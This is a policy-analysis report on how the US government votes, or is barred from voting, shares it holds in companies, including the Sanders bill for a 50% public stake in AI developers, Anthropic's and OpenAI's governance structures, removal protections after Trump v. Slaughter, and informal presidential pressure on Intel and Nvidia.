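A secretary who departs from her department's own voting policy, such as the Treasury's 2009 principles, breaks no law. A department could strengthen its policy by issuing it as a formal regulation, because courts generally make agencies follow their regulations until they repeal them. But a new secretary could probably repeal a regulation on voting within weeks, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters of public property and contracts from the usual duty to consult the public before changing a regulation.

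The main penalty for breaking a policy is therefore embarrassment, which depends on someone noticing. Outsiders might never know if neither the department nor the company publishes how the department voted.

### The president's power to dismiss the official who votes

A president may order a secretary to break a voting rule she would otherwise follow. Donald Trump signed the Intel contract himself, along with his commerce secretary and Intel's chief executive. If a secretary refused to vote as he wanted, he could dismiss her and have an acting secretary sign the ballot.

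American lawmakers have often dealt with this problem by giving decisions to boards whose members the president could dismiss only for good reason, such as neglect or misconduct. In June 2026 the Supreme Court made that solution much less reliable.

The case began in March 2025, when Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute let him dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six to three that the statutory protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned for the majority that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who can be accountable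 for it only if he can dismiss the subordinates who use it. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

The Court made an exception to this rule for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. It upheld their protection from dismissal at will by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls this the only exception so far for high-level officials. In *Slaughter*, Roberts noted that some offices carry no executive power. He also left open whether a president can dismiss judges on specialised courts at will. Those courts include the Court of Federal Claims, which would hear Intel's claim for damages.

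The Court also did not settle whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", whom a more senior official supervises, from removal. Older decisions let Congress protect some of them, but the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have called those decisions into question. An official who only calculates a ratio and fills in the ballot would have a better claim to protection than most, because the Court has been more willing to allow it for people with limited duties and no say over policy.

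### Whether a voting board could stay independent

Suppose Congress created a five-member board to vote the government's shares and let the president dismiss members only for neglect or misconduct. After *Slaughter*, the constitutionality of that protection would probably depend on whether voting shares is an exercise of executive power. The answer would affect several proposals, including the commission in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill on AI developers.

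Defenders of the board could argue that it has little in common with the FTC. Roberts relied on the commission's powers to make binding rules, decide cases against businesses and sue them. A voting board would have none of these powers. It would use the same rights as any other shareholder, and the other shareholders could outvote it.

The president's lawyers could answer that the board uses public property to carry out an act of Congress, which closely resembles executing the law. If the government held 20% of a company, the board's votes might also decide who ran the company. The dissenters in *Slaughter* objected that the majority left the reach of its rule unclear, and a voting board would be a good example of that problem.

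Both sides would look for precedents from the early United States, because the Court has given those great weight. The Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which bought back federal debt, is probably the closest precedent for a public body that manages securities. Most of its members were cabinet secretaries, but the chief justice and the vice president also served. The dissenters cited it as a partly independent agency, and the majority replied that the president could have removed even those two from the commission, though not from their main posts.

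The First Bank of the United States is a better precedent for the board. The federal government owned part of the bank, but the bank's directors were accountable only to the private shareholders. But the Court used this history to protect the independence of monetary policy, and a board that votes shares in chipmakers does not set monetary policy. Congress would therefore be unwise to rely on the protection surviving.

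Even a member who was right about the law might win too late. Slaughter waited 15 months from her dismissal to the final decision, and most companies elect directors every year. Some judges have ordered the government to keep an official in post while a case continues, and the Supreme Court let Lisa Cook stay at the Federal Reserve while hers did. But it kept Slaughter out, along with members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board. In the cases from those two boards, it thought the government faced the greater risk of harm if dismissed officials went on using executive power.

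### Rules that still work if the president dismisses the board

Congress has other ways to limit a board that votes the government's shares. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a minimum number of members for a meeting, a supermajority for decisions and Senate confirmation of new members. How useful these rules would be for a voting board depends on what happens to the government's votes when the board can't act.

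Suppose a five-member board needs at least four members present to meet, and the law requires an official to vote the government's shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders unless the board decides otherwise. If the president dismisses three members who disagree with him, the remaining two can't hold a meeting. The official must then follow the other shareholders' proportions, and the president gains nothing until the Senate confirms replacements. If the law instead let the secretary vote the shares whenever the board couldn't meet, the same dismissals would give the president's own appointee control of the votes.

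A fixed rule on how to vote avoids much of the problem. *Slaughter* concerns the president's power to dismiss officials, and it doesn't let him ignore a valid law on what those officials may do. The Constitution also gives Congress power to make rules about federal property, which includes shares. A ban on voting or a statutory duty to echo other shareholders' votes therefore binds an appointee loyal to the president as much as an independent expert.

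A court can also enforce a fixed rule more easily than a broad instruction to vote in the public interest. To check an echo vote, a judge needs only the ballot and the other shareholders' totals. To apply a public-interest standard, she would have to decide whether, for example, a merger was good for the country, and she would probably defer to the official's judgment.

Congress could also leave the votes with private managers, as in the Thrift Savings Fund. The president can't dismiss these managers because they aren't his subordinates, but the members of the board that hires them may now be easier to replace.

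### New Zealand's limits on ministers

In some parliamentary systems, a legislature can protect an independent voter without the constitutional objection that Slaughter met. The New Zealand Superannuation Fund, which will help pay for future public pensions, belongs to the state, but a separate body called the Guardians manages it. The New Zealand Superannuation and Retirement Income Act 2001 requires the Guardians to invest on a prudent, commercial basis and to have a written policy on how they use their voting rights.

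The finance minister may give the Guardians directions about the government's expectations for the fund's performance, including its risks and returns. The minister must put a direction in writing and present it to Parliament, and it can't conflict with the duty to invest commercially. The Guardians must consider a direction but don't have to obey it. If a minister wanted the fund to vote against a company's chair for political reasons, the Guardians could therefore refuse without going to court.

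As finance minister, Bill English used the power in 2009 to tell the Guardians that the government expected them to look for more opportunities to invest in New Zealand. He acknowledged that they still had to invest commercially, and the choice of investments remained theirs. This is a mild example, since he asked them to consider a broad preference rather than to vote a particular way, but it shows that ministers can state their wishes publicly without being able to enforce them.

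Ministers still have some influence over who the Guardians are. A nominating committee proposes candidates, but the government makes the appointments. The government generally needs a reason to dismiss a member, although the minister largely decides whether that reason is good enough.

The greater weakness is that Parliament could remove the Guardians' protection. New Zealand's courts can't strike down an act, so no judge could remove it the way the American court removed Slaughter's. But Parliament has only one chamber, which can change a law within days, and the government normally has a majority there. Since the country adopted proportional representation in 1996, that majority has usually depended on more than one party, so a prime minister who wanted to control the fund's votes would probably have to persuade a coalition partner first. An American president would find it harder to repeal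 a vote ban, because he would need both chambers and usually some opposition senators, but easier to replace the people who vote the shares.

### The main restrictions compared

The table applies the earlier definitions of "binding" and "discretionary" to the main cases. Nobody seems to have tested most of these restrictions in court, so several entries under enforcement are judgements about who would have the best claim.

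| Restriction | Legal source | Who can drop it | Who can enforce it | Binding or discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 bank rescue, no votes on stock from warrants | statute, carried out through share terms or a promise | Congress | the bank or an outvoted shareholder, probably | binding |
| CARES Act vote ban | statute | Congress | the company or an outvoted shareholder, probably | binding |
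| Thrift Savings Fund, no voting by officials | statute | Congress | fund members, perhaps | binding if a court accepts a claimant |
| AP7, normally no votes at Swedish companies | statute | Sweden's parliament | no obvious private claimant | binding if a court accepts a claimant |
| New Zealand Superannuation Fund, limits on ministers' directions | statute | New Zealand's parliament | the Guardians, by refusing | binding |
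| Eletrobras, 10% voting cap | charter, which a statute required for privatisation | the shareholders, by amending the charter | the chair of the meeting, who leaves out the excess votes | binding |
| Citigroup, echo voting with exceptions | contract | the Treasury and Citigroup together | Citigroup, through its proxy | binding |
| General Motors after its 2010 share sale, closed list of matters | contract | all four parties together | General Motors, partly by casting votes itself, and the other parties | binding |
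| Renault, cap on the French state's votes | contract, probably now lapsed | the state and Renault together | Renault, which could seek to remove the state's double votes | binding while it lasted |
| Intel, voting with the board | contract | the Commerce Department and Intel together, or Intel by waiver | Intel, perhaps only through damages | binding, but weakly |
| Treasury's 2009 shareholder principles | policy | the Treasury | nobody | discretionary |
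| Commerce Department's October 2026 letters of intent, non-voting stakes | policy until the parties sign final terms | the Commerce Department | nobody yet | discretionary |

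## State stakes in AI developers and the votes attached to them

The US government does not appear to have taken a direct stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI by early December 2026, so it has no votes there to restrict. It indirectly owns shares in other AI developers, including Meta and Google's parent company, through the main stock fund of the Thrift Savings Fund, which tracks the S&P 500. Private managers vote those shares. Proposals for stakes in the first three companies range from a gift of 5% of each company to a tax of 50%, and only the 50% proposal specifies who would vote the shares.

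### Trump's remarks and the 5% offer

The idea of giving the government shares came from the industry. In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper supporting a "public wealth fund", which would give every citizen a financial stake in AI-driven growth. On 5 June President Trump said that the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that OpenAI would donate its shares under the plan and that Anthropic was not taking part.

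In July, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that leading AI companies each give the US government 5% of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). One government vehicle, modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, would hold all the shares, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). The Alaska fund invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. The plan would probably need an act of Congress.

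Nobody seems to have published voting terms for the 5% stake. A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that no details of the White House discussions were public as of July. The voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). There is no sign of a later agreement to transfer shares.

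Who votes the shares would depend largely on how they are held. If one government fund held 5% of every leading developer, the same officials would vote at competing companies. Axios mentions another possibility, putting the shares into "Trump accounts", tax-favoured investment accounts for children. *Socialists want to turn AI into a $7B slush fund* (Moynihan, 2026) reports that Brad Gerstner, head of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, also wants companies to give up small stakes voluntarily and the government to pass them on to the public. If millions of people held a few shares each, most of them would probably never vote. Whoever managed the accounts might then vote on their behalf, as at the Thrift Savings Fund.

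Anthropic has set aside about 5% of its shares for the public's benefit without giving the government anything. Before its stock market listing, it put 846.8 million non-voting shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83.

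### The Sanders bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the government to own half of each large AI company and to vote its shares. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), has not become law. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported the release of the bill's text in June.

The bill would impose a tax, paid in shares, on companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10^25 operations. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate the AI part, so the rocket company SpaceX would have to part with xAI.

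Each company would issue new shares to the government until the government held 50% of every class of its stock. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100. Existing owners would not have to sell any shares, but each owner's fraction of the company would halve. The bill would override any limit in a company's charter on how many shares it may issue.

The Congressional Research Service describes the bill's share transfer as one-time, but whenever a company later issued shares, including shares for its staff, the bill would require it to issue the same number to the government. Buybacks would push the government's stake above half. If a company with 200 shares bought back 10 from private owners, the government would hold 100 of the remaining 190, or 52.6%, and nothing in the bill would reduce that stake again. A company that underpaid the tax would apparently owe enough shares to raise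 the government's stake to 60%.

A seven-member commission within the Treasury would "exercise all voting and governance rights". The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, but only from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The Senate majority leader would provide the lists for four seats, including the chair, and the Speaker of the House would provide them for the other three. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members could not own shares in AI companies, sit on their boards or have worked for one in the previous two years.

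The president could dismiss members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a protection that may not survive *Trump v. Slaughter*. The lists would still restrain the president somewhat, since a president who dismissed a commissioner could not simply appoint a friend. But the bill sets no quorum and has no fallback rule for the votes if the commission cannot act. It also doesn't stagger the first five-year terms, so if the first seven members took office together, one president would later fill all seven seats at about the same time.

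The commission would have to promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would have to use its votes to elect as many of its own representatives as it could to each company's board. Those directors would pursue the same goals, even against the financial interests of the company and its other owners. No one could challenge a board decision in court on the ground that it advanced the goals.

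This gives the commission very wide discretion. It could vote to close a polluting data centre or to keep it open for its workers, and a judge could hardly find either vote unlawful, because each would serve a different goal.

To protect competition, a firm limit would bar the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in a way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating" how they compete. This would plainly forbid using the votes to fix prices. It might also forbid what many supporters would most want from a state shareholder, such as making every developer delay its next model until it had passed the same safety test. Release timing is a large part of how AI companies compete, and the clause has no exception for safety.

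The commission would publish a complete record of its votes at least every quarter, which is more than the Commerce Department does for Intel. Its directors' conduct would be harder to follow because of an apparent drafting mistake. The bill requires an annual report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company, but it bars commissioners from serving on those boards, so on a literal reading the report would cover nobody.

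### Why half of the shares wins nearly every vote

A government with exactly half of a company's votes is one vote short of a majority, but it loses an ordinary vote only if every other vote is cast against it. If it holds 50 of 100 votes, for example, and 49 of the others are cast against it, it wins 50 to 49.

| Votes cast by the others | Government's share of the votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|
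| 50 | 50.0% | tie, so the proposal fails |
| 49 | 50.5% | government wins |
| 40 | 55.6% | government wins |
| 30 | 62.5% | government wins |

At a listed company with thousands of shareholders, some always fail to vote, as the turnout at Renault showed.

The effect on the board is even larger than the table shows. Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win. If nine seats are open and the government owns half of the company, with 50 of 100 votes, it can cast 50 votes for each of its nine candidates. If even one of the other 50 votes isn't cast, the other shareholders can cast at most 49 for each of their candidates, and the government fills all nine seats. A staggered board would delay this result, because only some of the seats come up for election each year.

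A merger or a charter change usually needs a majority of the votes outstanding, which here is 51, so the government would need one vote from another shareholder. The other shareholders have only 50 votes between them and could not pass such a measure without the government.

Holding exactly half the votes leaves the government slightly weaker than a majority owner. It could not by itself pass a measure by written consent or, under the default rule, form a quorum. The other shareholders could in theory block a meeting by staying away, but the boycott would fail if the owner of a single share attended. A company's best protection would be a charter that required a larger majority for certain decisions. If a decision needed two-thirds of the votes outstanding, the government would have to win a third of the other shareholders' votes. The bill does not override such thresholds.

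### Whether the state should vote at all

Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from humanity's writing, art and code, so the public should own half of the result. His bill also says Americans should have "a seat at the table" to make sure companies develop AI safely. It cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of sharing AI's wealth, but the passages it quotes don't endorse a 50% stake or a commission that elects directors.

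The argument from ownership supports a claim on the profits better than it supports a vote. A fund could collect half of the dividends without having any votes. GAO objected that a Social Security fund that did not vote its shares would strengthen the other shareholders. That objection would not apply here, because the Sanders bill would create new shares instead of having the fund buy existing ones. If the new shares carried no votes, every private owner would keep the same voting power as before the tax.

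Supporters of letting the state vote its shares object that non-voting shares would leave the same people running the company after the tax, while giving the government a reason to want the company to make money. Axios notes that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a vested interest when it considered whether to limit the release of a model. Votes would give the public some power to go with that interest. Directors with a duty to promote public safety could stop a dangerous product before its release, while a regulator might hear of it too late. Influence through votes that the commission must publish also has some merit, since a minister can put pressure on a company without leaving any public record.

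Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the bill would give the government both major control over AI companies and a reason to make sure they never failed. The bill partly addresses this objection by forbidding the use of the fund's money to rescue an insolvent AI company. But Congress could spend other money on a rescue, and would face great pressure to do so if the failure would wipe out the public's half. The vested interest that Axios describes would also remain if the government could vote its shares. The same administration would still regulate the companies, and a safety rule that cut their value by $10 billion would cost the fund $5 billion.

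A commission with half of the votes at every large AI company would also concentrate power that different founders and investors now hold separately. A president who gained control of the commission would have a decisive vote at all of these companies. The clause against coordination would restrain him only if somebody sued and won.

The tax would also make it expensive to raise money. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, the government already owns half, and the company sells new shares for $10 billion. It must give the government the same number of shares for free. The company is now worth $110 billion, of which the government owns $55 billion and the new investors $10 billion. The earlier private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion, a loss of 50 cents for every dollar the company raises. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic expected to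 keep about $117 billion from its November share sales. By the same arithmetic, sales of that size would have moved about $58 billion from the earlier owners to the government. Companies can borrow or spend their profits instead, but developers that need enormous amounts of computing power may not be able to get enough money from either.

The case for letting the state vote its shares therefore depends heavily on the commission staying independent, which is the weakest part of the bill. The case against is strongest when the state holds 50%. A state with 5% could publicly vote for a safety proposal, as any pension fund can, without being able to choose the board.

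### Anthropic, where two special shares outrank the public's

The influence of a vote also depends on the company's structure, and an ordinary vote at Anthropic has very little. The company's shares were trading on Nasdaq by 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the listing, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
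| A | the public, founders and other investors | one vote per share on general matters, but at most 49.9% in total |
| E | employees other than the founders | certain limited matters |
| F, a single share | a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| N | mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T, a single share | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | the election of a majority of the directors |

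Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose most of its board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised the company on the trust as lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it was to gain this power over time. The trust now has that power. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank.

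A government that bought Class A shares would therefore have no vote on most of the directors. On the remaining directors and on general matters, the founders could always outvote it, because they control 50.1% of the general votes while owning roughly a tenth of the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust, a decision in which ordinary shareholders have no part.

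The government's votes would matter more in two situations. First, if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, as Lichtenberg explains, which is a private version of echo voting. Second, the Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. The table assumes that a government owns 10% of the Class A shares and that every Class A holder votes.

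| Situation | Government's share of the general votes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| the founders agree | 4.99% | the founders |
| the founders are deadlocked | in effect 10% | the Class A holders |
| the Class F share has gone | 10% | the Class A holders |

If only half of the Class A votes were cast, the last two figures would be 20%. A government could double its voting power without buying a share if some founders left or fell out. The trust would still choose most of the board.

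Anthropic's Class N stock would suit a government that wanted to share in the profits and stay out of decisions. It has the same economic rights as Class A, and it generally turns into Class A when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, much as Gilson and Milhaupt proposed for foreign governments' shares. The government would have to get the stock directly from Anthropic, because Class N shares bought from Amazon would normally become voting shares in the sale.

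The Sanders bill would avoid these complications because it takes half of each class and defines equity in a corporation as its stock, including shares with no economic value. Anthropic would apparently have to issue the government a second Class F share and a second Class T share. If the two Class F shares split their 50.1% equally, the government would have 25.05% of the general votes from its Class F share and 24.95% from its Class A shares, for a total of exactly half.

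The second Class T share would matter more. If the trust and the commission each held one of two equal shares, neither could elect a Class T director without the other's agreement. Under Delaware law, directors ordinarily stay in office until someone elects their successors, so a deadlock would keep the existing majority in place. The charter provides for only one Class T share, so a court might have to decide how two would divide the power. The commission would also receive half of the employees' Class E stock, which would give it a say in whether the founders and employees could overrule the trust.

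### OpenAI and SpaceX

At OpenAI, ordinary shares carry even less power over the board. Fortune's *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring* (2025) reported the company's October 2025 reorganisation, under which the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove all the directors of the business, although it owned only about 26% of the equity at the time. A government that accepted 5% in ordinary shares could not vote on any director while this arrangement lasted, though it might have a vote on a merger or a charter change. Such a shareholder would give up very little by promising to vote with the board, as the Commerce Department did at Intel.

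The government's influence would depend on the terms OpenAI attached to the government's shares. If they included the right to appoint a director, a 5% stake would carry more influence than a far larger holding of ordinary stock. Under the Sanders bill, the government would get half of any class of stock that carried the foundation's appointment rights. If those rights came from a contract instead, the bill's tax might not apply to them.

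Elon Musk's power at SpaceX has long rested on shares with extra votes. Before SpaceX took over xAI, he reportedly held about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes. The merger and later share sales will have changed both figures, but the older ones illustrate the structure. The other owners held 58% of the equity and 21% of the votes, so if they all held ordinary shares, a government with 5% of the equity would have had less than 2% of the votes. Musk could win any simple-majority vote however the government voted, so restricting its vote would change nothing until he sold or lost his high-vote stock.

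A 50% tax on each class of shares would instead give the government half the votes. If a separated xAI kept the same division of votes, the tax would cut Musk's portion from 79% to 39.5% and the other owners' from 21% to 10.5%. Musk would then need all the other owners' votes to tie the government.

### Foreign governments that already own shares

Foreign governments have been quicker than Washington to invest in AI developers. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI in 2024 and has also invested in xAI and Anthropic. The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, jointly led Anthropic's funding round in February 2026. The xAI investments became stakes in SpaceX when the two companies merged.

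The public knows little about the votes attached to these stakes. One exception is the Anthropic shares that Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi state investor, bought from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2024, which carried no votes. Anthropic describes the holders of its current non-voting stock as mainly business partners, which suggests that financial investors such as GIC hold Class A shares, which carry votes. Even so, a fund with 10% of the Class A shares would normally have less than 5% of the general votes and no say over most of the board.

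Other governments invest in their countries' AI companies and sometimes want a role in company decisions. The Congressional Research Service reports that Chinese state investments in AI firms often come with certain decision-making rights. Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies in 2026.

A foreign fund that buys into an American developer may have to satisfy the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews such deals for security risks. CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Its rules exempt a stake of 10% or less of the votes if the investor holds it "solely for the purpose of passive investment", meaning the investor neither plans to control the company nor does anything inconsistent with passivity. A fund with 8% of the votes that began lobbying for a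 new chief executive could lose the exemption.

Stricter rules apply to businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and a large AI developer probably does at least one of these. CFIUS can review even a small stake in such a business if it gives the foreign investor any of the following:

- access to important technical information that is not public
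- a seat on the board, an observer's place there or the right to nominate someone to either
- a part in major decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares.

Under the last item, a foreign fund can vote its shares and still count as passive, so the American rules are much looser than a vote ban. Review depends mainly on what the investor can learn and whom it can place inside the company. A fund that owns 3% of a developer and votes at every annual meeting may fall outside the review, while one that owns 1% and has a boardroom observer falls within it.

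A foreign investor must notify CFIUS before acquiring at least 25% of the votes in certain sensitive US businesses if a foreign government owns at least 49% of the investor. Because the test is based on votes, a state fund could buy a large block of non-voting shares without meeting it, although other rules on critical technology might still require a filing.

CFIUS has no authority over what the US government buys. If Congress applied the same tests to those purchases, the Intel agreement would do fairly well, since it gives the Commerce Department no board seat or right to inside information. The Sanders bill would fail because it requires the government to put representatives on every board it can.

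## How a head of government can direct a company without voting

A foreign fund that lobbies an American company for a new chief executive may lose its status as a passive investor, but an American president can lobby for one without owning any shares. In November 2026, Donald Trump pressed the board of the chip designer Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive, and the board did so.

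Voting restrictions don't restrict a president's informal influence over a company. A president can telephone directors, make demands in public, or let a company worry about its contracts, licences and grants. He can do this to any large company, whether or not the government owns part of it, so the effect of a stake is the influence it adds.

### Pressure without shares

Rick Wagoner, who ran General Motors, resigned in March 2009 at the Obama administration's request. The Treasury didn't receive its shares until July, but its loans were keeping the company in business, and General Motors needed more of them. A lender in that position can get its way by refusing the next loan. In its shareholder principles, published two months after Wagoner resigned, the Treasury expressly kept this power.

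The fight over car dealers also began before the Treasury had its shares. General Motors and Chrysler planned to close many dealerships, and in early June 2009 senators attacked both companies for it. In *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, the law professors Kahan and Rock (2010) list this among several cases of political interference that followed the rescues, along with the constant pressure on Citigroup and other rescued banks to lend more to small businesses. Individual senators had no votes at General Motors, so a restriction on the Treasury's votes would not have bound them.

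Trump put pressure on Intel before the government owned a stake in it, and that pressure led to the stake. In early August 2025 he called on the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump in the Oval Office on 11 August and kept his job. Estrada (2026) reports in *Trump’s new corporate playbook* that Trump later said, "I liked him, I thought he was good." She adds that Trump had leverage because Intel had not yet been paid federal grants it was due. On 22 August Intel agreed to give the government a stake.

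Court documents described by Stan show how officials used that leverage. David Shapiro, the Commerce Department lawyer whom Trump later put on US Steel's board, told Intel's chief financial officer that the president expected to announce the deal that Friday. He advised Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The directors wrote in their minutes that the proposed terms were not attractive "in their current form", and two days later they approved a deal. Intel's lawyers say the board had won the immediate release of the grants. It is unclear whether Trump meant his call for Tan's resignation as a bargaining move, since he seems to have dropped it after they met.

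In the most recent case, Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026 after reports about his private life, and days later the board said it was not considering his return. Trump, Vice President JD Vance and the commerce and treasury secretaries worked to change the directors' minds, according to Madhani and Rugaber's *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (2026). Trump also dialled into a board meeting, according to a Semafor report cited in Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (2026). On 23 November the directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. ABC News' *'I made the deal'* (2026) reports that Trump said he had spoken to them "directly and indirectly" and had convinced them.

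Trump may be claiming too much credit. AI stocks had fallen after Huang left, and Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% on the day he returned, so the directors had a strong commercial reason to change their minds. But Nvidia acknowledged that they had relied on senior officials' assurances that Huang posed no national security risk, which nobody outside the government could have given with much authority. The government also controls which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and had earlier secured 15% of the revenue from sales of some older chips there, though CSIS points out that this is not an equity stake.

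The government owned no shares directly in General Motors, Intel or Nvidia when it intervened over their chief executives, so even a complete ban on voting government-owned shares would not have affected any of the three interventions.

### What the shares add

Owning shares makes interference easier to justify and harder to see. Kahan and Rock argue that ownership gives officials "virtually unlimited informal opportunities" to influence a company and makes doing so less politically damaging. They write that a Treasury official's suggestion to a chief executive at a cocktail party carries a different weight when the government controls 30% to 80% of the equity. An official who wants a factory kept open can more easily explain why it is his business if he represents the company's largest shareholder. The argument is weaker at Intel, where the government owns about 8%, although Intel also depends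 on the government for grants and defence work.

A stake also gives the government a financial reason to send the company customers. While the Intel deal was still under discussion, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government did not intend to meddle in Intel's business. Fortune (2025) reported that some analysts worried instead that companies would order more chips from Intel in the hope of pleasing the president.

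Some evidence suggests that this happened. In August 2025 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, was in Washington seeking relief from a proposed 100% tariff on imported chips. Trump and Lutnick urged him to have Intel make some of Apple's chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026). Apple got its exemption. Lincicome writes in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (2026) that Nvidia and SpaceX reportedly came under similar pressure before announcing their own deals with Intel.

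It is hard to say how much of this was due to the stake. The talks with Cook took place in the same month as the Intel deal, so the government may not have owned any shares yet. The government would have wanted Intel to succeed even without a stake, because Intel is the only company based in the United States that can make advanced chips. With the stake, the government also profits directly whenever a customer signs. No rule on how the government votes at Intel could stop officials from pressuring Apple.

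The best-documented intervention of 2026 at a company with a federal stake was Trump's social media post of 18 June, which announced that Apple had agreed to work with Intel on designing and building chips in America. Intel's shares rose 11% that day, leaving the company worth about $670 billion, according to Axios' *Intel shares surge 11% after Trump touts deal with Apple* (2026). That is a gain of roughly $66 billion, including more than $5 billion on the government's stake. Goswami (2026) reports in *Intel, Apple were in talks for months about chip deal* that the announcement surprised Intel's executives, although the two companies had been in talks for months. In August Lincicome still described the deal as unconfirmed.

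Such a post can limit what managers do next. If Intel had then rejected Apple's terms, its share price would probably have fallen and the president would have looked foolish. Trump could have published the same post about a company in which the government had no stake, but he could not have boasted of a profit for the public.

### Threats to sell, offers to buy

A president can also unsettle a company by hinting that the government will sell its shares. The hint works best if investors think the government's support is holding up the price. Fortune (2026) quotes the view that the government's investment "really turned it around" for Intel. Lincicome cites a Cato Institute analysis that found Intel would have been worth $268 billion less if its shares had merely kept pace with the semiconductor industry over the previous year. He accepts that some of the difference reflects Tan's management.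 The comparison can't separate that from the effect of the government's backing, so it gives only a very rough upper limit on what the backing was worth.

If the government threatened to sell its shares, other shareholders would bear most of the loss. In November 2026 Intel was worth about $300 billion. If a hint from the White House cut the share price by 10%, shareholders would lose about $30 billion, but the government would lose only about $2.4 billion of that. The limits on how the Commerce Department may sell its shares don't stop an official from talking about a sale. Nothing public suggests that anyone has made this threat at Intel.

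The government can also offer to buy more shares, a reward that officials can withhold from a company that is short of money. The offer may be a threat to a healthy company, particularly Intel, because the department's promise to vote with the board apparently doesn't cover shares it buys on the market. A threat to buy is less credible than a threat to sell, because the department would need both money and legal authority to buy.

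Contracts give a government shareholder steadier influence. In April 2026, the Pentagon invested $1 billion in the rocket-motor business of L3Harris, a defence company. Three months later, L3Harris signed two agreements with the administration and Lockheed Martin to expand production of missile propulsion systems. It called the agreements its largest to date. Lincicome treats this as favouritism, but the Pentagon may simply have wanted more rocket motors and used both the investment and the contracts to get them.

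The government is now both an investor in L3Harris and a very important customer. The company's managers can't easily tell in which role it is making a request, and they may lose government orders if they refuse what it asks as an investor. The rare-earth mining company MP Materials is in a similar position. The Pentagon is its largest shareholder, and a government contract guarantees the company a minimum price well above the market rate.

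### An owner that is harder to sue

Scholars who studied the 2009 rescues worried that the government had gained an owner's influence without an owner's legal duties. Kahan and Rock illustrate those duties with a hypothetical businessman, Victor Black, who controls two companies, owning 60% of the first and 80% of the second. He makes the first give the second a cheap deal. Each dollar this shifts to the second company costs Black 60 cents and gains him 80, while the first company's other shareholders lose 40 cents and gain nothing. They can sue him in Delaware, where the court will ask whether the price and the process were fair and can block the deal or award damages.

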